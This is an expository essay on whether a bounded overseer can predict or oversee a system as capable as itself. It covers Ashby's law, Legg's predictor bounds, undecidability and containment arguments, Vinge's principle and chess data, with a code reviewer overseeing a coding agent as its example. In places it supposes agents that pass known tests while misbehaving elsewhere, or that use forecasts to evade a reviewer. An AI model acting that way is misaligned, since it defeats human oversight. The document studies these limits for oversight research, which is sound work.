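# Predicting and overseeing systems at least as complex as the overseer

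## What it means to predict, check and oversee an equal or stronger system

To oversee a system is to judge, approve or correct what it does. A building inspector oversees a contractor, and an operator oversees a reactor. Usually the overseer understands the work at least as well as whoever does it, or can wait to see how it turns out. Oversight is hard when the system is at least as capable as its overseer and its mistakes may be too harmful to wait for. Logicians and engineers worked on parts of this problem in the middle of the twentieth century. It has become a practical problem because AI developers now ask people, and weaker models, to supervise models that write code faster than any person and often better.

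The *overseer* is the person or system that must judge another system, called the *target*. Every real overseer is *bounded*, meaning it has limited program length, memory, computing time and skill. Whether a bounded overseer can reliably forecast what an equal or stronger target will do is a separate question from whether it needs to, because an overseer that cannot foresee a result may still be able to check it or block it.

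### Five tasks for one reviewer

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on its own. A human reviewer must approve each program before it runs on the company's servers, but the agent is the better programmer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme version, in which a model produces a million lines of intricate code and people cannot reliably tell whether it follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. This section uses a smaller example, a program that plans routes for forty delivery vans.

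The reviewer could try to predict the program character for character before the agent writes it. Such *exact prediction* is close to hopeless even between equals, because two competent programmers with the same job will choose different names, a different order and perhaps a different algorithm. Even a correct prediction would be of limited use, because the reviewer would still need to work out what the program does.

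*Property prediction* requires less. The reviewer might forecast only that the program will pass the company's tests, a fixed set of inputs with known correct outputs. Many different programs would pass, so the reviewer need not know which one to expect. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), build a research programme on this difference. Passengers in a self-driving car cannot predict each of its actions, but they only need to predict whether it will get them there safely. A bad system can also have predictable properties. The correctness of a classifier that sends every complaint to the wrong department is as predictable as that of one that is always right. The choice of property also matters. "Passes the tests" is much narrower than "does no harm", since the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of.

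A *statistical forecast* predicts the failure rate across many programs, rather than whether a particular one will fail. If 20 of the agent's last 1,000 programs failed, the reviewer can expect roughly 2% of the next thousand to fail, as long as the jobs stay similar. That is enough to decide how many repair staff to hire, but it doesn't help the reviewer decide whether to approve a particular program.

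*Verification* starts after the program exists. The reviewer reads it, runs it in isolation, or demands a proof that it is correct. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a kind of prediction in which the predictor may also look at the output. They note that judging is easier with the output in hand, but someone has to run the system first, and for some systems the delay is unacceptable. With the route planner, writing the program harms nobody, so the reviewer can step in before it runs. The reviewer has no such chance with an agent that types commands directly into a live server.

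Finally, the reviewer can grade programs, and the developers can use the grades to *train* the agent to write better ones. Burns and colleagues study this arrangement with a weak model in the reviewer's place. They hope that a strong model already has some internal grasp of whether code does what the user asked, so that the supervisor only has to draw it out. They also warn that the strong model may learn to imitate the supervisor, mistakes included. The reviewer doesn't need to predict a program to grade it, but somebody may need a forecast after the grading ends, to decide whether the good behaviour extends to programs that nobody graded.

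### Four meanings of "at least as complex"

The agent is stronger than its reviewer at programming. "More complex" might mean that or one of several other things, and a system can exceed its overseer on one measure while falling far short on another.

*Description complexity*, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. It is very low for a string of a million zeros, which a short program can print, whereas it is about 3.3 million bits for a million random decimal digits, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. *Computing time* is the number of steps a system takes to reach its answer. *Size* is the amount of memory a system occupies or, for a neural network, the number of its parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. *Skill* is how well a system does at a particular task,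 and it is the only one of the four that can't be defined without specifying a task.

A long running time makes a program's result hard to predict only when there is no shortcut to that result. One line of code that adds 1 to a counter until it reaches 10<sup>30</sup> would take about 32 trillion years at a billion additions per second, but anyone can predict that the counter will end at 10<sup>30</sup>. If we replace the addition with a scrambling function of the sort cryptographers use, and feed each result into the next step, the program grows by perhaps a few dozen lines, and nobody knows how to find its final value without running essentially all the steps.

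The stored random digits are the opposite case. A program that holds them in a table answers any query at once, but an overseer with half the memory cannot hold the whole table and must guess the rest. Size is also an unreliable measure of complexity, since a network with a trillion parameters all set to zero does nothing of interest. Nor does skill require size. A chess program far shorter than an office suite can beat every human player, and a person who understands each line of its code will still not find its next move by reading it. The claim that "no system can predict its equal" therefore has several meanings, depending on how the systems are compared, and a proof of one may not prove the others.

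### Some targets, most targets, and targets built to win

Claims of impossibility also differ in how many targets they cover. The claim that a reviewer with a fixed set of methods will misjudge some program is far weaker than the claim that it will misjudge most programs, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. The standard proofs that prediction is impossible establish only the weaker claim, by constructing a program that obtains its predictor's forecast and does the opposite. They also don't show that a single program defeats every predictor, since a different reviewer might predict that program correctly.

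If the agent is adversarial and has seen the company's tests, it can write a route planner that gives correct answers on those inputs and does something else on the rest. Such a program may be extremely rare among all programs of its length, but the reviewer can't rely on that rarity because the agent didn't pick the program at random.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, while an average-case figure holds over a stated range of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. A reviewer who judges 99.9% of programs correctly will make about 1,000 mistakes in a million, and the percentage doesn't show whether those mistakes involve misspelt labels or back doors. If the agent starts writing more of the kinds of program that the reviewer misjudges, the 99.9% no longer applies, because the mix of programs has changed.

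Zhou and colleagues place a third aim between a system that is provably right everywhere and one that is probably right on average: a system whose failures someone can see coming. They imagine six self-driving systems that all have the same average validity, 62.5%. The failures of one depend on how winding the road is and those of another on fog. Two more depend on both. The last two fail in no pattern that a simple predictor can pick up. Passengers can use the first system safely by keeping to straight roads, although its average is no better than the others'. The formal definition of *unpredictability* is the smallest expected error that any predictor within a given budget can achieve:

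$$Q(p,\mathcal{E},\mathcal{F}_b)=\min_{\hat p\in\mathcal{F}_b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V\mid i,s,u),\,v)\big]$$

Here *i* is the job, *s* the system and *u* the user. *V* is the outcome of interest, *v* the outcome that actually occurs, and *p* the true probabilities of the outcomes. Jobs, systems and users are drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{E}$, *S* is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of predictors within the resource limit *b*. Under this definition, predictability depends on both the target and the class of predictors. If *b* is the number of features a predictor may use, the systems that depend on both road and fog are hard to predict with *b* = 1 and easy with *b* = 2.

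The definition is also average-case, which matters for safety. Suppose a system causes a disaster on one job in a million and *S* is the squared error. A predictor that always forecasts "no disaster" has an expected error of one in a million, so the system counts as almost perfectly predictable.

### Hayek's argument from classification

The suspicion that nothing can fully understand its equal is old. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on theoretical psychology, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that anything that classifies objects must have a more complex structure than those objects. If so, the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

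Hayek argues that the mind explains an event by building a model of it, which means classifying many elements jointly. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings, *n*, under which the apparatus classifies it. To respond differently to any two objects that differ under any heading, the apparatus needs a separate response for every combination. Ten yes-or-no headings give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. Hayek measures the complexity of the apparatus by this larger number, so the apparatus is always more complex than the object. His simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has one length, but the machine must be able to respond to many. By the same reasoning, a brain that explained ours in detail would need a higher order of complexity, and it would be unable to explain itself in turn.

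Hayek's argument is weak in how it measures complexity. It compares the number of properties by which one object is classified with the number of different objects the apparatus can tell apart. This shows that a classifier for a whole range of objects needs more responses than any one of them has properties, but not that a system cannot predict one particular system of its own kind. A copy of a deterministic program, given the same input and started an hour earlier, predicts the original perfectly and is no more complex. This works because the copy has to predict only one system, and because the original does not take the copy's output as input. The example does not answer Hayek's separate argument that a mind that fully explained its own picture of the world would have to include a picture of that picture, and so on without end.

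Hayek allowed for an exception in which people who knew the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that reproduced its action and predicted what it would do, much as they build calculators whose results they cannot state in advance. His limit therefore applies to the unaided brain. Lewis (2017) reads Hayek's main argument against reductionism in psychology as based on computation rather than emergence. The exception fits that reading well, since a limit on computing capacity should move when the explainer gets more capacity.

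The distinction between explaining a principle and explaining a detail is probably the most durable part of the discussion, and it holds despite the problems with the counting. Someone who understands clockwork knows that the hands will turn at a constant speed, but cannot work out from the principle alone how fast a particular clock will run. The difference between property prediction and exact prediction is much the same.

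### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Hayek drew heavily on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms. Oliva's *The Road to Servomechanisms* traces this influence through Hayek's later work. The bibliography of Hayek's *The Sensory Order* lists six items by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist. In 1956 Ashby published the law of requisite variety, which is about regulation, or keeping a quantity within acceptable bounds despite disturbances, as a thermostat does.

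Ashby set the law up as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table determines the outcome for each pair. The table's one restriction is that different disturbances must lead to different outcomes if the regulator always makes the same response. Here is such a table with nine disturbances, three responses (X, Y and Z) and outcomes *a* to *i*, with the regulator's best choices in bold.

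| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | **a** | b | c | **d** | e | f | **g** | h | i |
| Response Y | i | **a** | b | c | **d** | e | f | **g** | h |
| Response Z | h | i | **a** | b | c | **d** | e | f | **g** |

The regulator has reduced nine possible outcomes to three (*a*, *d* and *g*). No regulator, however it is designed, could do better with a table of this kind, because a given outcome appears at most once in each row. With three rows, each outcome can result from at most three disturbances, so nine disturbances produce at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. To hold the outcome constant, the regulator would need nine responses. In logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses, here 3.17 − 1.58 ≈ 1.58 bits.

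A real situation may not fit such a table. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) points out that the law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, so whether an application is valid depends on the counting too. Ashby also gave a version for tables with repeats. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times under the same response, the minimum number of distinct outcomes falls to 9/(3*k*), and with *k* = 3 the three responses could be enough for perfect regulation.

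A code reviewer has only two responses, approve and reject, to an agent that might submit any of millions of programs. Two responses are enough to keep every dangerous program off the servers, because rejection always has the same outcome, which is that nothing runs. The hard part is knowing when to use each response. In Ashby's game, the regulator sees the disturbance before it moves, and Ashby showed that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to transmit information. A reviewer who cannot tell a safe program from a dangerous one must treat both alike, and so either lets some harm through or blocks useful work.

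An overseer's unused powers do not count toward its range of responses under Ashby's law. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates what a system can do from what it will do in operation, and applies the law only to what it will do. By that standard, a reviewer who is allowed to reject programs but approves every one has only one response.

A regulator can work without containing a full model of what it regulates. A thermostat on a water bath cannot predict that someone is about to lower a cold flask into it, but it reacts once the temperature drops. Some error must therefore occur before the correction, which is tolerable in a water bath but much less so when a program is about to delete a customer database.

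Ashby later seemed to require more. In 1970 he and Roger Conant published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". In their own theorem, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but the model may be trivial, and it depends partly on how the observer chooses to describe the regulator. The reviewer can therefore keep dangerous programs off the servers without reproducing the agent's reasoning, as long as the reviewer detects the danger in time and has the power to reject the programs.

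## Why no predictor works on every system as complex as itself

No single predictor works on every target as complex as itself. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved this for targets that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A copy that starts early can still predict the original, which is a problem for Hayek's suspicion that nothing can explain its equal.

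In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads the symbols printed so far and predicts the next one, with unlimited time, memory and data. It *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, no matter how many it makes first and even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one. No real overseer has such favorable conditions, so a limit that holds for these predictors also holds for real overseers. Complexity here means description complexity, written *K*.

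### Predicting a target by running it

Every target has at least one predictor that is always right. It consists of the shortest program that generates the target's sequence, plus a few instructions that count the symbols so far, run the program until it has printed one more symbol than that, and output the last one. These instructions are the same for every target, so the predictor is longer than the shortest program by at most a constant *c*.

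A reviewer can do the same with a second copy of the coding agent if the agent is deterministic or the reviewer can fix its random choices. This doubles the computation, and the copy needs all of the original's input. If the agent reads a customer's email during the job, a copy that ran before the email arrived may act differently.

A target's complexity alone doesn't determine how hard it is to predict, because a predictor can sometimes be far simpler than its target. Legg's example is a random string followed by 0s forever. If the string is a billion bits long, the target's description complexity is about a billion bits, but a program that always forecasts 0 will make roughly half a billion mistakes and then predict every bit correctly. A short predictor can also learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block, however long and random the block is, by copying the block from the record once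 it has seen it.

### The diagonal argument

Every target has a predictor, but no single predictor learns every target. We can prove this with the *diagonal argument*. For any predictor, we can build a target that runs the predictor on everything printed so far and then prints the opposite of the forecast.

Take a predictor that forecasts whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. Its opposite begins like this:

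| Symbols so far | Forecast | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The target prints 101010..., and the majority rule is wrong every time. A predictor that predicts 1 first and then always predicts the opposite of the previous symbol is right every time. But this alternating rule is always wrong on 0000..., which the majority rule predicts perfectly.

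Combining the two rules helps, but the combination still fails on some sequences. Suppose a third predictor follows whichever rule has made fewer mistakes so far, and follows the majority rule when they are tied. It makes one mistake on 101010... and none on 0000.... But it is wrong about every symbol of its own opposite, 110001110001.... After eleven symbols of that sequence, the majority rule and the alternating rule have made seven mistakes each. A rule that repeats the symbol from six places back would predict the sequence correctly from the seventh symbol on, but adding that rule would create a new combination with its own opposite.

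Legg's lemma is the general version. For every predictor *p*, there is a computable sequence ω on which *p* is wrong at every step, and

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c.$$

The bound holds because the target consists of the predictor plus a loop and an instruction to flip the answer, and the loop and instruction take a fixed number of bits.

A predictor that tosses coins can avoid always being wrong, but it can't be sure of being right more than about half the time. The target can simulate the predictor to estimate how likely each forecast is, then print the less likely symbol. Legg notes that such a predictor does no better than one that guesses completely at random.

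### How complex a general predictor must be

A lower bound follows almost at once. Suppose *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It never learns its own opposite, so that sequence must have complexity greater than *n*. But the opposite is at most *c* bits more complex than *p*. Therefore

$$K(p) > n - c.$$

This is Legg's main theorem, and the bound is nearly exact. Legg constructs a predictor of about *n* bits that learns all these sequences. It runs every program of length up to *n* in parallel and uses one whose output matches the record. Some programs stop printing, and the predictor has no general way to identify them, so Legg stores the number of programs that print forever. Once that many have produced the next symbol, the predictor stops waiting for the rest. Programs that eventually stop printing may cause errors early on, but only until they have all run out of output.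 For *n* = 1,000, storing the number takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

Such a predictor exists, but Legg shows that beyond some *n*, no consistent formal system can prove of any particular program that it learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. If such proofs existed, a program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor that the proof is about. Apart from a fixed part, the search program would only have to contain the number *n*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. But by the lower bound, the predictor it printed would have a complexity of about *n* or more. For large *n*, a short program would have printed something that no short program can print, so the search can never succeed. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some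 true statements unproved. Legg estimates that these proofs become impossible at an *n* of around 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A reviewer who wants to predict one agent doesn't need a proof that the predictor is fully general.

Legg also strengthens the diagonal argument so that one sequence defeats every predictor shorter than *n* bits. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor with the fewest mistakes so far predicts. That predictor is wrong at every step, so in the long run they all make infinitely many mistakes. No predictor shorter than *n* bits ever learns the sequence, even though its complexity is only about *n*.

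These sequences are extraordinarily slow to compute. One short predictor will learn every target that, from some point on, prints its *n*th symbol within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. That covers practically any program people would bother to run. After seeing *n* symbols, the predictor tries every program of length up to *n* for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each. After 100 symbols, a single forecast takes up to about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps. For the targets overseers actually face, then, the main obstacle is the predictor's running time rather than its length.

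Legg's lower bound also applies to time and memory, because a target that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite bit needs barely more of either than the predictor does. A predictor that takes up to a second per forecast will get every forecast wrong on some target that takes barely more than a second per symbol.

### Halting, harm and containment

The best-known use of the diagonal argument is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that takes another program's code and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops". Given its own code, D would stop exactly if it doesn't stop, so H cannot exist.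 The halting problem is therefore called *undecidable*.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs the number 7. If one could, we could find out whether any program T stops by applying it to a new program that runs T silently and then outputs 7.

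Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, replace the number 7 with harm. Their program runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that harms people. The program does harm if and only if T stops, so a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

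Alfonseca and colleagues define containment strictly, requiring a control strategy to block the machine when it would do harm and let it run otherwise. Without the second requirement, rejecting everything would be enough. The theorem doesn't rule out a reviewer who approves only programs that come with a proof of safety, though such a reviewer would reject some harmless programs. They also allow for approximate solutions, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

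The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published a reply within weeks. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but engineers reason about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

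I think the reply is right, but picking out a particular program is not quite enough.

Even for a fixed program that runs whatever code it receives, determining which inputs will lead it to do harm is as hard as the halting problem. A coding agent with access to a command line comes close to being such a program. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the machine will run arbitrary programs. CSER also disputes this assumption, arguing that designers could build a capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any computation, but people choose their computations for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle because of this ability. CSER grants that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice.

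Limiting program size also changes the problem. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the *busy beaver* problem of deciding whether a simple machine with *n* internal states writes as many symbols before halting as any such machine can. For each *n*, some method can settle this, but the method's complexity must grow without limit as *n* does. Legg's lower bound has the same form.

### Predictions with a time limit

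Whether a program will delete the customer database within an hour is decidable, because the reviewer can run it in isolation on the same input for an hour and check. The reviewer doesn't need to know what the program would do after a trillion years.

Adding a time limit to a property also puts it outside Rice's theorem, which covers only properties that depend entirely on what a program computes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses this to challenge another claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would arguably not be intelligent, however good its answers, so intelligence may depend on speed as well. Fox concludes only that Rice's theorem cannot settle whether intelligence is decidable.

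*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building only AI systems that are certain to stop. A standard neural network meets this condition because it performs a fixed number of operations per input. If the input has *L* bits, an overseer could in principle check all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs, but an input of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, would require about 10<sup>301</sup> checks. Putting the network in an open-ended loop, as agents require, removes the guarantee that it will stop, although a cap on the number of steps restores it. For systems that stop, the paper also suggests testing each output as it appears and replacing any bad one with a harmless default, which takes less computation. This method verifies outputs instead of predicting them, and somebody must still supply a test that recognises bad ones.

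Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next rewrite. The paper accepts that a single finite system is decidable, though only with an enormous amount of computation. It also argues that a second AI couldn't solve the problem as supervisor, because it would have to be as general as the system it audits. The proof applies Rice's theorem to rewrites, so it again applies only to methods meant to work in all cases. A supervisor that may refuse any rewrite it cannot certify doesn't need to be that general, though it may end up refusing nearly all rewrites.

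No prediction method that works for every program is much faster than running the program. This follows from the diagonal argument used to prove the *time hierarchy theorem*. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the theorem in 1965, showing that computers with sufficiently more time can solve problems that they cannot solve with less. Suppose that a method could always forecast, within half an hour, whether a program will output "yes" within an hour on the same computer. A programmer could write a program that spends half an hour applying the method to its own code and then outputs the opposite of the forecast, with nearly half an hour left. The forecast would be wrong, so no such method exists.

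Particular programs can still have shortcuts, as the counter in the previous section does. An overseer whose computer is ten times as fast as the target's can also run the target and finish first. The theorem is mainly a problem for an overseer that has less computing time than its target and wants a method that never fails.

### Two devices that predict each other

The diagonal argument does not depend on computers. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a version for anything that answers questions about the universe it belongs to, whether by prediction, observation or memory. Wolpert calls this an *inference device*. It has a setup, which includes the question, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a setup with which it correctly answers "does the quantity have this value?" in every possible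 history of the universe consistent with that setup.

No device can infer everything, because none can correctly answer the question "will your answer be no?" In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) uses two people to illustrate a second result, about pairs of devices. Bob must say whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice must say whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

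The proof requires the two devices to be *distinguishable*, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Without this condition, it might be impossible to ask both questions at once, and the devices can sometimes infer each other. The theorem also requires guaranteed correctness. It makes no assumption about computing power, chaos or the laws of physics, and it holds even if somebody programs the right answer into the device beforehand, because the device's final conclusion may still be wrong.

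The theorem rules out only *mutual* inference. One device may still infer the other, and the proof does not require the inferring device to be the more powerful one. In oversight, this means that a reviewer and an agent cannot both be infallible about each other's conclusions, but a simple reviewer might predict a sophisticated agent that cannot predict the reviewer. The theorem also does not imply that either will be wrong often.

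### When the target cannot obtain the forecast

A diagonal target must act on its predictor's forecast. To get that forecast, Legg's target runs the predictor, and Turing's program D runs H. A real agent may lack the reviewer's code or the time to run it. For example, an agent that must answer within a minute cannot simulate a reviewer who takes an hour over each forecast. An agent also cannot reproduce random choices that the reviewer keeps secret.

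This gives the overseer a reason to keep forecasts private and to have more computing time than the target, though neither guarantees correct forecasts. A target that has seen enough of the overseer's past decisions might learn to anticipate new ones without running any of the overseer's code. The target may also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the diagonal argument, such as greater intelligence, which is the basis of a separate impossibility argument by Roman Yampolskiy.

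### Public forecasts that come true

Even a target that reads the forecast and reacts to it may be predictable. Social scientists worried about such reactions long before AI developers did, because people change their behaviour when they hear a prediction. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani describe an apparent regress in which the forecaster allows for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the new forecast, and so on forever. Their earlier paper, *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), answered it by showing that a correct public forecast can exist if reactions are continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

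Suppose a city publishes a forecast of the share of drivers who will take a certain bridge, and the more traffic it forecasts, the more drivers stay away. If the forecast is *f*, the share who take the bridge is 0.9 − 0.6*f*. If the city forecasts 90%, only 36% of drivers take the bridge. If it corrects the forecast to 36%, 68.4% take it, and if it corrects the forecast again to 68.4%, about 49% do. But if the city forecasts 56.25%, exactly 56.25% of drivers take the bridge. A forecast that produces the outcome it describes is called a *fixed point*.

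If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, there is always at least one forecast that matches the outcome it produces. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some point in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

The diagonal target avoids correct prediction because its response to the forecast changes abruptly. For example, an agent might do harm whenever the published probability of harm is below 50% and behave well otherwise. Any forecast below 50% then makes harm certain, and any other forecast prevents it, so no published probability is correct. If the agent's probability of harm instead varied continuously with the forecast, a correct forecast would exist, but it might be close to 50%, which would hardly help a reviewer decide whether to approve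 the agent's work.

Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster still has to know how the target reacts. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. There may also be several fixed points. A forecast that a bank is safe and a forecast that its depositors will panic can each come true if people believe it, so the forecaster's choice between them determines the outcome.

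### Predicting at a coarser scale

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no shortcut gives its result much faster than running it step by step. He suggested that such processes explain why complex systems are so hard to model. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a related claim about AI, arguing from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive system will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways.

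A system can be irreducible and still be predictable enough for an overseer, who may not need every detail. An office contains roughly 10<sup>27</sup> air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The temperature of the room is still easy to forecast.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells where a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule for the simplified row. They required that simplifying the row and then applying the new rule give the same result as running the original automaton and then simplifying. They found predictable new rules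 for some irreducible automata, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes that a predictive theory may simply depend on finding the right level of description.

The simplified automaton omits small-scale details by design, and an overseer may care about some of them. The reviewer may be able to forecast how much memory an agent's programs will use, much as one can forecast a room's temperature without tracking each molecule, but this kind of forecast can miss a back door in a single line of code.

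## Predicting an agent more skilled than its observer

A target that never sees a forecast of its behaviour can still be hard to predict if it is better at the task than its observer. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter reproduced on the forum LessWrong: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can make a character rich or strong by saying so, but someone has to think up the character's brilliant ideas.

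### Vinge's principle

*Vinge's principle* is the claim that when a task is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could have played those moves against Kasparov and done as well as the machine. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict all its moves, even though they had written the program.

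Anyone who can predict the machine's every move can play as well as it does, but a player that good may still be unable to predict it. Regan (2023) found in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* that the top chess programs agree on the best move only 75–80% of the time. If one of these programs predicted that another would choose the same move it would, it would be wrong about once every four or five moves.

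### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even knowing its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
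2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

The argument that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions can also make them ignores time. A reader commenting on the Arbital article pointed out that a person could carry out Deep Blue's computations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At one position a minute, without sleep, the person would need about 68,000 years to find a single move. The prediction would be exact, but the person could not play the move before the clock ran out. In less extreme cases, being slow is not a serious handicap. An author can spend a month on a deduction that a fictional detective makes in a second, and a reviewer who can keep a coding agent waiting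 for a week may foresee what it would have done in a minute.

The same step also leaves out information the observer may have. A guard who finds a burglar's written plan can predict each stage of the burglary, even if the guard could not have planned it.

Someone with a machine can make the same decisions as a smarter agent without being equally smart. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, a chess program running on a phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, estimates that it played above the highest human rating on record, though with a wide margin of error. A beginner with the same program on a second phone could predict its moves without being a great chess player. Arbital's version of the principle excludes such cases by specifying prediction "without machine aid", but real overseers do have machines. The overseer's machine has to be a very close copy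 of the agent's, however. Regan describes a position in which a program's evaluation can change with the amount of memory set aside for positions it has already examined.

The proof also applies only to a predictor who is never wrong. Someone could predict 99% of a superintelligence's decisions without contradiction, because the 1% they missed might be exactly the decisions that made it superior. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical forecasts are still possible. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but the proof doesn't establish how fast it grows.

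Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible. This conclusion also requires the premise that some of the unpredicted actions could do harm. For example, people can predict that a chess program's legal moves will all be harmless, even though they can't predict every move. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. It deliberately concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable.

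### How often players choose the engine's move

Chess has good data on partial accuracy. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) compares the moves of tournament players, grouped by Elo rating, with the first choice of Rybka 3, then one of the strongest chess programs. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the share of the points each is expected to score against the other, so a player rated 200 above an opponent should score about 76%. The table shows how often players at each rating matched Rybka's first choice in games from 2006 to 2009, and the score the Elo formula gives them against an opponent rated 2700.

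| Player's rating | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Expected score against a 2700 player |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 50% |
| 2600 | 54.2% | 36% |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 5% |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.2% |

Regan and Haworth limited how far ahead the engine searched, which they estimated gave it a rating of about 2650 to 2700. Players about as strong as the engine chose its move only 56% of the time, while club players who would lose almost every game against it chose it 43% of the time. Many moves are easy to find, such as recapturing a piece, and in other positions several moves are about equally good. A forecaster who correctly predicts nearly half of an agent's actions may therefore be far less skilled than the agent.

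These players were choosing their own moves rather than trying to guess the engine's. The percentages measure how well an observer would do by predicting that the engine will play the move the observer would choose. Someone who had studied the engine might do better. Regan and Haworth also left out the first eight turns of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

Even a good rate per move gives almost no chance of predicting a whole game. Suppose an observer forecasts each move with 55% accuracy and sees the actual move before forecasting the next one. If the forecasts are independent, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is

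$$0.55^{40} \approx 4 \times 10^{-11},$$

or about 4 in 100 billion. At the 75–80% rate for top engines, it would be between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 7,500.

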